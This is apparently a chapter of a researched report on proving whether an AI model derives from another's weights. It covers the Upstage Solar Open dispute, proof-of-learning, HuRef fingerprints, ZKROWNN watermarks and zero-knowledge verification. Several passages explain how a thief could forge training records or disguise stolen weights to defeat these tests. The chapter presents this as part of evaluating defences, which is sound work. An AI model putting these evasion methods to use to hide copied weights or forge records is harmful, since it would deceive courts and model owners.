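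An accused company's silence is weak evidence of guilt, because the company is in a poor position to clear itself. It could deny that it controlled the accounts, but it cannot examine its alleged link to an account that the accuser hasn't named. If it opened its training data to show that they contained none of Claude's answers, sceptics could reply that it had left out the incriminating part.

Anthropic could make its accusation easier to check without publishing everything. It said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, but many of them have a commercial or political interest in the outcome. An auditor acceptable to both sides could examine a random sample of the accounts and report how strong the links were. A dated commitment to the logs would also rule out later additions.

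How much checking is necessary depends on what the accuser wants to do. A company that suspects distillation can close the suspected accounts on its own evidence, and if it is wrong, an innocent customer loses access to one service. If a government wants to bar a developer from its market, the developer should first have a chance to answer the evidence, if necessary before a judge in a closed hearing.

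## How an accused developer shows that a model is its own

The companies accused of distilling Claude could not answer evidence they had never seen. In January 2026, the Korean start-up Upstage could examine the charge against it, because its accuser published the evidence and anyone could download both models. Upstage showed its training records a day later.

### The Solar Open dispute

On 30 December 2025, Upstage presented Solar Open 100B, a language model with about 100 billion weights, as part of a government project to build Korean AI models. Five teams were competing, and one would be eliminated in January. According to KoreaTechDesk, the science ministry judged originality by whether training began from random weights and whether the developer could trace the whole run. A model that reused another's trained weights did not count as "from scratch".

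On 1 January, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's Solar Open derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that he cited a 96.8% similarity in parts of the two models' normalisation-layer (LayerNorm) weights. Ko did not allege theft, because Zhipu had published its weights for others to use. He accused Upstage of entering a fine-tuned Chinese model in a publicly funded Korean project, and he had to prove derivation, as the owner of stolen weights would.

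Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, replied the next day in front of about 70 people from industry and government. Digital Today reports that about 2,000 more watched the livestream at any one time. Kim showed training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. According to KoreaTechDesk, these records showed a three-month run that began from random weights. The model's error started high and gradually fell, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose.

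Kim also objected to Ko's statistics, saying that LayerNorm weights look alike in most language models, so the comparison was like opening two English dictionaries and noticing that their contents were similar. Upstage had repeated the comparison using Pearson correlation instead and found no match.

Ko then apologised. Asia Business Daily dates the apology to 3 January, while VentureSquare's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* gives 2 January. He accepted that similar LayerNorm values could hardly show that two models shared weights, and said he had raised the suspicion without rigorous checks.

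A smaller dispute concerned code. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations* reports that Ko had deleted his original analysis but still claimed that Solar Open used most of GLM's training code. Kim answered that developers like Zhipu don't publish their training code, so nobody could have copied it. Upstage had reused some open-source code for running the finished model and corrected the licence notice, but reusing such code doesn't make one model a derivative of another.

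### Why a similarity of 0.99 was not evidence

A normalisation layer multiplies each number passing through it by a separate weight. These weights usually start at 1 and remain mostly positive, so even unrelated models' weights have a high cosine similarity. The Pearson correlation subtracts each model's average weight before computing the cosine similarity, so it measures whether the two models' weights rise and fall in the same places.

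Take two lists of four weights:

a = (0.9, 1.1, 0.9, 1.1)
b = (0.9, 0.9, 1.1, 1.1)

The products of matching entries are 0.81, 0.99, 0.99 and 1.21, which add up to 4.00. The squares of each list's entries add up to 4.04, so the cosine similarity is 4.00 / 4.04, or about 0.99. Both lists average 1, and subtracting that average from every entry leaves (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The products are then 0.01, −0.01, −0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0, so the correlation is 0 and knowing where a is high doesn't help us predict where b is high.

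For any two uncorrelated lists with positive averages, the cosine similarity is

1 / √((1 + u²)(1 + v²)),

where u and v are the standard deviations of the lists, each divided by its list's average. In the example both are 0.1. If both were 0.23, the cosine similarity would still be 0.95. A high score may therefore show only that each model's weights lie fairly close to their own average.

Ko's company, Sionic AI, later published a re-analysis, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, that reached the same conclusion. It compares the disputed pair with INTELLECT-3, which another developer fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, and with Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft developed independently.

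| Pair | Relation | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | Parent and fine-tuned model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar Open | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM-4.5-Air | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

By cosine similarity, Solar Open looks closer to Phi than to GLM. This comparison is slightly unfair, because the 0.95 for GLM is an average over layers, while the Phi figures seem to come from the most similar layer of each pair. But the most similar layer of Solar Open and GLM also has a cosine similarity of 0.99 and a correlation of 0.02, so the disputed pair looks just like the unrelated ones. Each list has 4,096 entries, and unrelated lists of that length typically have correlations of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, by chance.

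The match between GLM and INTELLECT-3 would mean little if fine-tuning had left the LayerNorm weights unchanged. Sionic AI found that fine-tuning had changed over 90% of the values in the first three layers, but under 10% from the fourteenth layer on. The changes were so small that the correlation stayed close to 1.

Someone who copies a model might insert or remove layers, so that layer 10 of the copy corresponds to layer 12 of the original. Sionic AI therefore compared every layer of Solar Open with every layer of GLM. The average correlation was 0.013 between layers in the same position and 0.011 between layers in different positions, with no sign of a shifted match.

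News reports give Ko's original figure as 96.8%, but Sionic AI gives it as 0.99, and neither explains the calculation. In the re-analysis, the cosine similarity of matching layers ranges from 0.94 to 0.99, so 0.99 most likely describes the most similar layer and 96.8% an average over some group of layers. The re-analysis also gives an average of 0.9497 for matching layers and a standard deviation of 0.0012, which is inconsistent with that range because the standard deviation would be larger if even one of the 47 layers reached 0.99. Anyone can recompute these figures from the public weights. The argument doesn't depend on which figures are right, because uncorrelated weights can easily produce any of them.

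A few days later, the same two measures revealed a real case of reuse. Lee's *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* reports on a comparison between the vision encoder in a model by Naver Cloud, another of the five teams, and the one in Alibaba's Qwen. A vision encoder turns images into numbers that a language model can process. The cosine similarity was 99.51%, about as high as in the Solar Open dispute, but this time the correlation was also high, at 98.98%. Naver acknowledged that it had used Qwen's encoder. AJP's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* adds that Alibaba's licence allowed this, so the encoder was derived but not stolen.

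### What cleared Upstage

The low correlation invalidated Ko's evidence but did not prove that Solar Open was independent. A thief can rescale LayerNorm weights much like those of a hidden neuron, by doubling one and halving all the weights that multiply its output. Using a different factor for each of the 4,096 weights in a layer would destroy the correlation without harming the model. Sionic AI therefore labels the relation between Solar Open and GLM "unclear" on this evidence and recommends stronger white-box tests such as HuRef.

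One of Kim's other arguments was weak. He said that the LayerNorm weights made up only about 0.0004% of the model, which is correct, since 48 layers with two sets of 4,096 weights each contain 393,216 of the 102.6 billion weights. But so small a part can identify a descendant, as the comparison with INTELLECT-3 shows. Kim also said that the remaining 99.9996% was completely different from other models, which does not follow, because Ko's comparison had not covered those weights.

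The model's design gave Kim better evidence. Its tokenizer has about 196,000 entries and GLM-4.5-Air's has about 150,000, and they share only about 80,000. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), which Upstage dated three days after the session, lists 48 layers, while Sionic AI gives 46 for GLM-4.5-Air. Ordinary fine-tuning would not change the number of layers, but a developer can add layers to a copied model, as Upstage had done to make SOLAR-10.7B.

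Upstage cleared itself quickly mainly because the weights were public. Outsiders could demonstrate the flaw in the accuser's evidence without seeing training records or taking Upstage's word. Kevin Ko, a machine-learning researcher at the Korean company Kakao, publicly concluded that Solar Open did not derive from GLM. Anyone still in doubt could run a stronger white-box test on both models.

The training records addressed how Upstage had made the weights, which Ko's comparison had left open. But people watching a presentation could only judge whether the charts looked plausible, not repeat the training or check that the checkpoints led to the published model. The ministry announced a further round of verification before its January evaluation, where a closer examination of the records would have been more useful.

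Upstage's technical report describes its training data, including 4.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text, without releasing all of it. Coslett's claim that an accused developer must disclose its data to prove its innocence therefore did not hold in this dispute. But Upstage had already published its weights, and the evidence against it was poor. An accused developer that keeps its weights secret would find it harder to respond.

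If both models had been closed, Ko could not have compared their LayerNorm weights. He might have based an accusation on similar answers or a leak. Kim could have shown the same charts, but outsiders could not have checked whether they belonged to the model Upstage was offering. A white-box comparison would also have required Zhipu's weights, and Zhipu, which had not made the accusation, would have had little reason to give them to a Korean ministry. Upstage would have had only its training records as evidence.

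### What logs and checkpoints can prove

A training log is a file of numbers, and anyone who has seen a few can write a convincing one, but an examiner can check whether the claimed run was possible. Upstage planned to train on about 20 trillion tokens in three months, using 480 of Nvidia's B200 processors. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each active weight, and Solar Open activates about 12 billion weights per token. Training on the 19.7 trillion tokens that Upstage prepared would therefore take about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 380 trillion per second for each processor over 90 days. This is around a sixth of a B200's rated maximum, so the schedule was realistic.

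Such a calculation can expose a careless lie, but it doesn't show that the run took place. The government had helped provide the processors, so it could also ask for their usage records. Three months of heavy use would be hard to explain if Upstage had only fine-tuned GLM, which would normally take far less computation. But usage records don't show what the processors were computing.

Checkpoints are harder to fake than logs because an examiner can load them and measure their performance. If the log records a certain error after 5 trillion tokens, the checkpoint saved at that point should produce the same error. But a thief with the finished weights could damage them by varying amounts and present the results as earlier stages of training. To rule this out, the examiner has to check that training leads from each checkpoint to the next.

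### Re-running parts of the training

Jia and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2021 and called it proof-of-learning. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, describe the record as a set of intermediate models together with the data used to reach each one. The procedure is as follows:

1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, along with the training settings and the exact order of the data.
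2. A verifier chooses some of the intervals.
3. For each one, the verifier loads the first checkpoint and repeats the recorded training steps on the recorded data.
4. The verifier measures the distance between the resulting weights and the next recorded checkpoint, and accepts the interval if the distance is below a threshold ε.

The threshold is necessary because computers round their results, and different processors may add the same numbers in different orders. Two honest runs of the same steps can therefore produce slightly different weights.

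The choice of intervals matters too. A thief could train a model honestly for a while, then insert the stolen weights and continue from there. If only one interval in 1,000 is false, a verifier who re-runs ten at random will find it 1% of the time. But the insertion would cause an unusually large change in the weights, so Jia and colleagues had the verifier re-run the intervals with the largest changes. To avoid such a jump, the thief must spread the change over many intervals. If half of all intervals are false, ten random checks will all miss less than once in 1,000 tries.

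This procedure exposes what the accused wants to protect. The verifier needs the checkpoints and at least the data for the chosen intervals. The accused can commit to the rest and keep it hidden, but someone it trusts still has to see part of its weights and methods.

Verification is also expensive for large models, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this cost as an unsolved problem. Repeating 1% of Solar Open's three-month training run would take the same 480 processors about a day, which a government could afford. But checking 1% of a run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars would cost millions.

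### Forging a training record

Proof-of-learning is useful only if a thief cannot forge a passing record with little computation. Jia and colleagues argued that forging one would take at least as much computation as training the model. Zhang and colleagues disproved this within months by choosing the checkpoints first and then constructing data that appeared to lead from one to the next.

A model with a single weight w shows how this is possible. Suppose the model predicts w for every example, and training on an example with the correct answer y replaces w with w − η(w − y). The thief wants to claim that one step with η = 0.1 took the weight from 0.2 to 0.5. Solving for y gives 3.2, and a verifier who repeats the step gets

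0.2 − 0.1 × (0.2 − 3.2) = 0.5.

The record passes even though the thief never trained anything. An answer of 3.2 might look suspicious beside ordinary data, but the thief can take smaller steps. A step from 0.20 to 0.21 requires an invented answer of only 0.3.

In a real network, one example affects a huge number of weights at once, so the thief cannot find the right example by solving an equation. Zhang and colleagues instead adjusted a data point gradually until training on it produced nearly the desired checkpoint. The same kind of search is used to alter an image so that it fools a classifier. They showed, in theory and in experiments, that forging a record took significantly less work than producing an honest one. Adapting this attack to a language model would be harder, because a thief can change a pixel slightly but can only replace a token with another token.

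A thief could also exploit the threshold ε by dividing the path from random weights to the stolen ones into intervals small enough to stay under it. If two neighbouring checkpoints are closer together than ε and the recorded training hardly moves the weights, the interval passes whatever the data are. A verifier can lower ε or reject intervals in which almost nothing changes, but ε must stay high enough to accept rounding differences from honest training.

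*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) reports more general weaknesses. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, fixing them properly would require a better understanding of how training changes a network's weights. Researchers cannot yet prove that forging a convincing training record takes at least as much work as training the model.

Forgery also undermines claims about training data. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that a successful forgery makes a model appear both to have trained and not to have trained on the same examples. Even an accused developer whose weights were its own could use a forgery to hide that it had trained on a rival's answers.

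### Evidence prepared during training

A developer can make its record more credible by publishing a dated commitment to each checkpoint as training proceeds. A thief could then no longer wait until it was accused to invent a history. And if the developer committed to a nearly finished model before the owner's weights existed, its model cannot derive from them. Upstage could not have used that argument, because Zhipu released GLM-4.5-Air in July 2025, shortly before the government selected the five teams in August. But commitments made during training would still have shown that Upstage had not produced its checkpoints overnight.

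Later research has tried to make verification more efficient and forgery harder. *Training-Verifiable and Ownership-Protected Neural Networks* (Deng, 2026) presents PoLO, a system that divides training into stages and adds a chain of watermarks to the model. The verifier checks the watermarks instead of repeating the training, which also reduces the risk of exposing the training data. Deng reports that this method uses 1.5–10% of the resources needed by earlier verification methods and detects the watermarks with 99% accuracy.

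The experiments used small image collections such as CIFAR-10, so they give little indication of how the system would perform on a model of Solar Open's size. Cryptographic proofs of training would replace the approximate re-run with an exact check, but would require much more computation from the developer. PoLO must also be in place from the start of training, so a developer in Upstage's position could not add it after being accused.

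## Proving a fingerprint or watermark in zero knowledge

An accused developer's training records convince only people who can inspect them, and the same is true of an owner's weights. A zero-knowledge proof might solve this problem for the owner. The owner would run a white-box comparison on its own machine and publish a short proof of the result, which outsiders could check without seeing the weights. This would refute the premise that the owner can convince only people who inspect the underlying evidence.

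### What the owner would have to prove

Suppose the owner has published a commitment c to its weights. Let F be a program that computes a model's fingerprint, S the suspect model's weights, and d a measure of the distance between two fingerprints. The owner proves that it knows weights W and a random string r for which

H(r, W) = c and d(F(W), F(S)) ≤ t.

The equation ties the hidden weights to the commitment, and the inequality means that the fingerprints differ by at most an agreed threshold t. Who can give such a proof depends on who has access to the suspect model.

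| Suspect model | What the verifier sees | What stays private | Who can give the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | The suspect's weights, the owner's commitment | The owner's weights | The owner alone |
| Open to queries only | Questions and answers, the owner's commitment | Both models' weights | The owner alone, but only about answers |
| Secret | Both commitments | Both models' weights | Neither side alone |

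If the accused has published its weights, the owner can give the proof without anyone's cooperation. As with the customer lists in Bamberger and colleagues' example, the roles can be reversed, and the accused has to give the proof if only the owner's weights are public.

If the accused only sells access to its model, the owner can't compute F(S) and has to prove something weaker, for example that its committed model and the accused's service give the same answers to a recorded set of questions. The verifier should query the service directly, since the owner could otherwise invent the replies. The proof then rules out tampering with the committed model's answers, but the matching answers are still only black-box evidence.

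If both models are secret, neither developer knows the whole witness. Each could publish its model's fingerprint with a proof that it computed the fingerprint correctly from committed weights. Anyone could then compare the two fingerprints, but the fingerprints and anything they revealed about the weights would stay public permanently.

Alternatively, the two sides can compute the distance jointly. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* describes the usual technique, in which each side splits each of its secret numbers into shares that add up to that number. Counting modulo 100, the owner might split 7 into 62 and 45, keep the 62 and send the 45 to the accused. Each share alone could belong to any number from 0 to 99. The two sides can add shared numbers without communicating, but multiplying and comparing them takes more work. At the end, they combine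 their shares of the result and learn only whether the distance is below t.

A joint computation is correct only for the inputs that the parties supply, so the program must also check each input against a commitment. The program should output only yes or no. If it gave exact scores, an accuser could submit a series of invented models and work out the accused's fingerprint from the results. Outsiders would need a separate proof that the parties had followed the procedure.

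### HuRef's fingerprint

*HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023), presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, describes an early version of the whole scheme for language models. It builds on the observation that later training hardly changes the direction of the vector formed by all of a model's weights. Ten descendants of Meta's LLaMA-7B had a cosine similarity of more than 99.5% with it, while four independently trained models of the same size scored below 2%.

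Another experiment deliberately changed the direction by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B with an added penalty for staying similar to the original. When the similarity fell to 97%, the model's average score on eight benchmarks dropped from 63% to 40%. At 87%, the model was close to guessing. But a thief can change the direction without any training by reordering the neurons, which doesn't affect the model's answers.

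HuRef therefore compares three products of matrices that stay the same when a thief rearranges the weights:

- M₁ = X Q Kᵀ Xᵀ
- M₂ = X V O Xᵀ
- M₃ = X U D Xᵀ

Each row of X is the embedding of one chosen token. Q and K are the weights that produce an attention layer's queries and keys, and V and O are its other two weight matrices. U and D are the weights leading into and out of the hidden neurons. ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns.

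The rearrangements cancel out in these products. If a thief rotates queries and keys together, Q becomes QR and K becomes KR, and

QR(KR)ᵀ = QRRᵀKᵀ = QKᵀ,

because RRᵀ is a rotation followed by its reverse. Reordering the hidden neurons has no effect on M₃ for a simpler reason. In the two-neuron network described earlier, the input weights were 1 and −6 and the output weights 2 and 3, so the product of the two matrices is 1 × 2 + (−6) × 3 = −16. Swapping the neurons only swaps the two terms of the sum.

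Zeng and colleagues fill X with rare tokens to make the products stable under fine-tuning as well. They tokenize a large standard text corpus and take the 4,096 least frequent tokens that appear in it. These tokens seldom appear in later training data, so later training hardly changes their embeddings. HuRef computes the three products for each of the model's last two layers, which gives six matrices with about 100 million entries in total. The similarity of two models is the cosine similarity of these entries.

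| Pairs compared | Average similarity | Most difficult pair |
|---|---|---|
| Seven base models, each with two descendants | 99.56% | 98.98% |
| LLaMA-7B and 13 descendants, all with one another | 94.14% | 75.60% |
| 28 independently trained models, all with one another | 0.38% | 46.29% |

Any threshold between 47% and 75% would have sorted all these pairs correctly. The unrelated pair that scored 46% was OPT-6.7B and OPT-30B, two sizes of the same Meta model, so a low threshold could lead to a false accusation within a model family. In a separate test, Zeng and colleagues identified the right parent from 18 candidates for all 51 descendants they had collected.

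The fingerprint would be less reliable if a thief took an unfinished model. Zeng and colleagues saved checkpoints while training a small model with 350 million weights. The weights at steps 10,000 and 60,000 had a cosine similarity of only 56%, compared with 94% for those at steps 310,000 and 360,000. A thief who stole an early checkpoint and did most of the training might therefore end up with a low score, even though the final model would still derive from stolen weights.

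### The published picture and what it reveals

Zeng and colleagues decided against publishing the six matrices because the matrices would reveal too much about the model. In the slides for their talk, they give the example of a model's width, the length of its embeddings. The rank of a fingerprint matrix, the number of independent rows in it, cannot exceed this width. If a model's embeddings have 2,048 entries, its fingerprint matrices have 4,096 rows but a rank of at most 2,048, so anyone could read the width from the rank. Someone who also knew the embeddings could often solve for QKᵀ itself.

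Instead, the developer publishes a picture of a dog generated from the matrices. A small neural network condenses the matrices into 512 numbers, and StyleGAN2, an image generator trained on dog photographs, turns these into the picture. Related models should produce similar dogs, and LLaMA-7B and its descendants all produced dogs resembling a Croatian sheepdog. In a test, 72 people matched the 51 descendants' pictures with those of 18 base models with 94.74% accuracy.

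The public can use the picture for a quick check, but it is not suitable as evidence in court. According to the slides, StyleGAN2 occasionally generates similar dogs for unrelated models, or different dogs for closely related ones.

By design, the picture also reveals the model's ancestry, so a company that had quietly and lawfully built its product on a public model would disclose this to its customers and competitors by publishing it. The accompanying proof leaks nothing further, but zero knowledge cannot protect information in the published result.

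### What HuRef's proofs certify

A developer could publish the wrong dog, so HuRef adds a zero-knowledge proof that the developer knows a model and a matrix X for which:

1. the model and X match a published commitment;
2. the six matrices follow from X and the weights in the model's last two layers;
3. the picture follows from the six matrices.

In HuRef's other proof, the developer computes the exact similarity between its private model and one public model, publishes the number, and proves that it is correct. An owner would use this proof against an accused party that had published its weights. The proof doesn't depend on the image generator.

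Zeng and colleagues report the computing power they used to train the condensing network, which took two hours on one graphics card, and to test rival methods, which took eight days on four larger cards. They don't report how much generating a proof takes, so the experiments support the fingerprint but not the claim that developers have the computing power to prove it.

The three conditions also do not require the rows of X to be the model's own embeddings of the prescribed rare tokens. *SELF* shows that a dishonest accuser can search for input tokens that make two unrelated models look similar under HuRef. If the accuser may choose the tokens, it can produce a valid proof of high similarity to an innocent rival's model. The checking program should therefore take the token list from a fixed public rule and look up the embeddings in the committed weights.

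### Disguises that HuRef misses

Zhu and colleagues changed all three products by using the normalisation layers, which Zeng and colleagues had left out of their equations for simplicity. Zeng and colleagues believed that they had covered every rearrangement that preserves a model's architecture and output.

Suppose a token's embedding is (2, 1), the normalisation weights are both 1, and the query weights are (1, 4). Ignoring the part of normalisation that adjusts the embedding's overall size, the model computes the query as

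2 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 × 4 = 6.

A thief doubles the second normalisation weight and halves the second query weight. The model's result is still 6 (2 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 × 2). But HuRef multiplies the embedding directly by the query weights, so its result falls from 6 to 4 (2 × 1 + 1 × 2). Zhu and colleagues combined changes to the normalisation weights with a rotation of all the embeddings, and the disguised model behaved exactly as before.

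HuRef could defeat this disguise by including the normalisation weights in its products. *SELF* avoids the problem of chosen tokens by using only the singular values and eigenvalues of attention weights, but it also leaves out the normalisation weights, so rescaling them would alter its fingerprint too. *SELF* gives a trusted verifier temporary access to both models, which it treats as necessary for legal proof. In principle, a developer could instead prove in zero knowledge that it had computed the singular values correctly.

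HuRef still works well when nobody tries to defeat it. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) tested HuRef on 48 modified models from six families, and HuRef identified the right parent every time. Two methods based on planted secret answers had success rates of 52% and 58%. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) tested an adapted version of HuRef on 29 pairs of models, and it perfectly separated related pairs from unrelated ones. That paper proposes a different weight-based fingerprint and leaves larger models, merging and deliberate evasion by fine-tuning for further study.

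### ZKROWNN: proving a watermark without showing the trigger

*ZKROWNN* (Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2023) protects a different secret, the information needed to find the watermark. It assumes that the suspect model is public and that the owner watermarked its model before the theft.

The watermark comes from an earlier method called DeepSigns. The owner picks about 1% of its training images as triggers and fine-tunes the model until its average activations on them, in one chosen layer, encode a string of bits. The checking program recovers the string from the suspect model as follows:

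1. Run the suspect model on the trigger images as far as the chosen layer.
2. Average the activations over the images.
3. Multiply the averages by a secret matrix, and use the sigmoid function to turn each result into a number between 0 and 1.
4. Round each number to 0 or 1.
5. Compare the bits with the owner's string, and output 1 if the share of wrong bits is below a threshold.

The verifier sees the suspect model and the threshold. The trigger images, the matrix, the string and the choice of layer stay private.

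Sheybani and colleagues wrote the program as an arithmetic circuit, a fixed network of additions and multiplications, and used a proof system called Groth16. Such circuits can't easily handle decimals or the sigmoid function, so the researchers scaled the decimals up to whole numbers and replaced the sigmoid with a polynomial that closely follows it. They tested the system on two small networks, one that recognises handwritten digits (MNIST) and one that classifies small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Each carried a 32-bit watermark in its first hidden layer.

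| | Digit network | Photograph network |
|---|---|---|
| One-time setup | 68 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Generating the proof | 45 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 127 bytes | 127 bytes |
| Checking the proof | 29 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| Key needed for checking | 16 megabytes | 35 kilobytes |

Any number of courts, customers or journalists could check the same proof, but they would have to trust whoever ran the setup, because anyone who kept the random numbers used in it could forge proofs. A new circuit requires a new setup.

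The digit network has only about 670,000 weights, and LLaMA-7B has 10,000 times as many. Even at that size, the researchers had to calculate a small part of the first layer outside the circuit because of memory limits. In 2025, the same research group's *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives* still described the extension to large language models as a possibility.

Their timings also give a rough idea of how long HuRef's proof would take. Proving the multiplication of two 128 × 128 matrices took 19 seconds. HuRef's six matrices for LLaMA-7B require about 1.5 trillion multiplications, around 700,000 times as many. At the same rate, the proof would take five months, and the key for generating it would fill about 150 terabytes.

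A verifier can check a large matrix product, AB = C, without recomputing it. The verifier picks a random list of numbers v, and the prover shows that A(Bv) = Cv, a test that a wrong C would almost certainly fail. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes over 1,000 times fewer multiplications than computing AB. Sheybani and colleagues decided against such shortcuts because the best ones required the prover and verifier to exchange messages, and they wanted a single proof that anyone could check. But a hash of the committed matrices can supply the random numbers in place of a verifier, so the five-month figure is a limit of this early system and not of zero-knowledge proofs in general.

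### Why the watermark needs an earlier commitment

ZKROWNN assumes that the owner follows the procedure honestly. A dishonest accuser could use it to claim any public model, because the proof shows only that some trigger images and some matrix produce the string, and such a matrix always exists.

Suppose the suspect model's average activations on a few arbitrary images are (2, 1), and the accuser wants the bit string 10. The accuser uses (2, 1) as the matrix's first column and (−2, −1) as the second. Multiplying the activations by this matrix gives 5 and −5, the sigmoid turns these into about 0.99 and 0.01, and rounding gives 1 and 0. The accuser can get a 32-bit string in the same way, and the proof will be valid.

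A dated commitment to the trigger images, the matrix and the string prevents this if the owner made it before the suspect model existed. An unrelated model would then have about a one in four billion chance of matching all 32 bits, if each bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1 and independent of the others. The proof would have to include the commitment, which the original circuit does not.

A thief could also reorder the neurons in the watermarked layer. Their average activations would then no longer line up with the rows of the secret matrix, and the program would recover a meaningless string. The owner could work out the new order by comparing the public suspect model with its own, but would have to prove that it had only reordered the rows of the committed matrix, not replaced them.

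ZKROWNN works only if the owner planted a watermark before the theft. HuRef doesn't need a watermark, because it measures something that every trained model already has.

### A valid proof of a bad test

A zero-knowledge proof guarantees that someone ran a test correctly, but not that the test is good evidence of theft. If Zhipu had kept the weights of GLM-4.5-Air secret and had itself accused Upstage of copying them, it could have proved that some of the two models' normalisation weights had a cosine similarity of 0.99. The proof would have been valid even though Upstage had not copied the weights.

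Outsiders could not have computed the Pearson correlation instead, because they would not have had Zhipu's weights. But they could have run the same cosine test on unrelated public models and found that these also scored 0.99. A verifier can therefore judge a test without seeing any secret weights, as long as the test is public and enough comparable public models exist.

Secrecy also makes it easier for an accuser to run 100 different tests and publish a proof only for the one that came out best. If the tests were independent and each wrongly flagged an unrelated model 1% of the time, the chance of at least one false match would be about 63%. To prevent this, the accuser should commit to its weights before the court or another neutral party chooses the test.

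An expert with access to the weights can investigate anything odd, for example by undoing an apparent rotation of the embeddings and comparing again. A zero-knowledge proof covers only the specified comparison, so a thief who disguised the stolen weights well could truthfully prove that they were far from the owner's. The accused therefore gains less from these proofs than the owner does. HuRef makes such a disguise easier because every developer has to use the same public program and can use it to test changes to their weights.

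### An accused who refuses to take part

No cryptographic method can force the accused to give a proof. If its weights are secret, it can ignore the request, and the owner has only its own half of the comparison. Either side can also prevent a joint computation by refusing to take part.

Zero-knowledge proofs make a refusal to cooperate more suspicious. Suppose that 90% of guilty developers and 60% of innocent ones would refuse to hand over their weights. A refusal then multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. If the accused only has to give a proof that reveals nothing but the result, perhaps just 10% of innocent developers would refuse. If 90% of guilty ones still did, a refusal would multiply the odds by 9. These percentages are invented, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them.

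This argument works only if an innocent developer has little to lose. A proof that took months of computing would be a serious burden, and a rival could impose it repeatedly with new accusations. A developer might also doubt the test and refuse rather than risk a false match that it could not explain without disclosing its files. Before drawing conclusions from a refusal, a court should check that the test rarely flags unrelated models and that the accuser has some other evidence.

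Courts could also order the accused to provide a proof. This would be much less intrusive than an order to produce the weights, so the accused would find it harder to object that complying would expose its trade secrets. The order would still have little effect on a company beyond the court's reach.

HuRef avoids part of the problem by asking every developer to publish a fingerprint and proof with each new model. Nobody would have to accuse a particular developer first, and a missing fingerprint would be conspicuous. Governments could make publication a condition of public contracts, and the Korean science ministry could have asked all five teams in its competition to publish too. But a company that stole weights and used them only internally would have no reason to publish anything.

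### Whether the committed weights are the ones in use

If the accused commits to an innocent model but serves customers a stolen one, a valid fingerprint proof applies to a model that no customer uses. Zeng and colleagues call this a substitution attack. They address it with another zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a given reply from the service came from the committed weights.

Customers may want the same kind of proof for reasons unrelated to theft. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, points out that a provider could save money by secretly serving a smaller model than it advertises, and presents a proof system that would expose this.

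A verifier could query the service through ordinary customer accounts, keep the replies, and later demand proofs for a random sample, so the accused wouldn't have to prove every reply. The service would need to sign each reply when sending it, so that it couldn't later deny having sent it. If it had used the stolen model for one reply in ten, a sample of 50 would include at least one of those replies 99.5% of the time. The method fails if the accused can recognise the verifier's accounts, or if it reserves the stolen model for customers whose traffic the verifier never sees.

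## The three-tier proposal for proving model identity

A zero-knowledge proof about committed weights is only as reliable as the test it certifies, and someone still has to link those weights to a real model. Coslett's proposed solution to the trust paradox combines a fingerprint with three ways of attesting to it. In Tier 1, the owner measures its model's fingerprint and proves that it is close to a public reference. In Tier 2, a protected processor measures the fingerprint, so others don't have to trust the owner's measurement. Tier 3 would replace the processor with a zero-knowledge proof of the whole calculation.

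### Gaps between probabilities

Before choosing a token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. It turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If z₁ and z₂ are the two highest logits, and p₁ and p₂ the corresponding probabilities, the total cancels out of the difference between their logarithms:

log p₁ − log p₂ = z₁ − z₂.

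If the top three logits are 5.0, 3.8 and 3.2, the gaps between them are 1.2 and 0.6, no matter how the model scores the rest of its vocabulary. A customer of a service that reports log-probabilities can therefore measure the same gaps as someone who holds the weights. Doubling the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are, halves both gaps but leaves their ratio the same.

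Coslett's technical note *Gap Invariance* proves these facts with a proof checker. It concludes that any difference between a customer's measurement and the owner's must come from the model itself, rounding, or a service that reports too few probabilities, not from the conversion to probabilities. An accused developer controls both the rounding and how many probabilities the service reports.

Most of the pattern in these gaps is common to all language models. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026), independently of Coslett's work, measured the top 2,000 logits of several model families on text from ten books. The logits of every model fell almost on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rank. The slope stayed between 1.41 and 1.70, although the largest model was more than ten times the size of the smallest. Coslett likewise found that one normalised gap varied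 by only 1.4% across 31 checkpoints. Such a number might help confirm that a service runs a genuine language model, but it can't be used to identify the model.

The fingerprint therefore leaves out the common pattern. Coslett describes the top logits with a simple random process, the Poisson point process, and lists how far a model's logit gaps depart from that process's predictions over a set of prompts. The Euclidean distance between two lists measures how different the models are.

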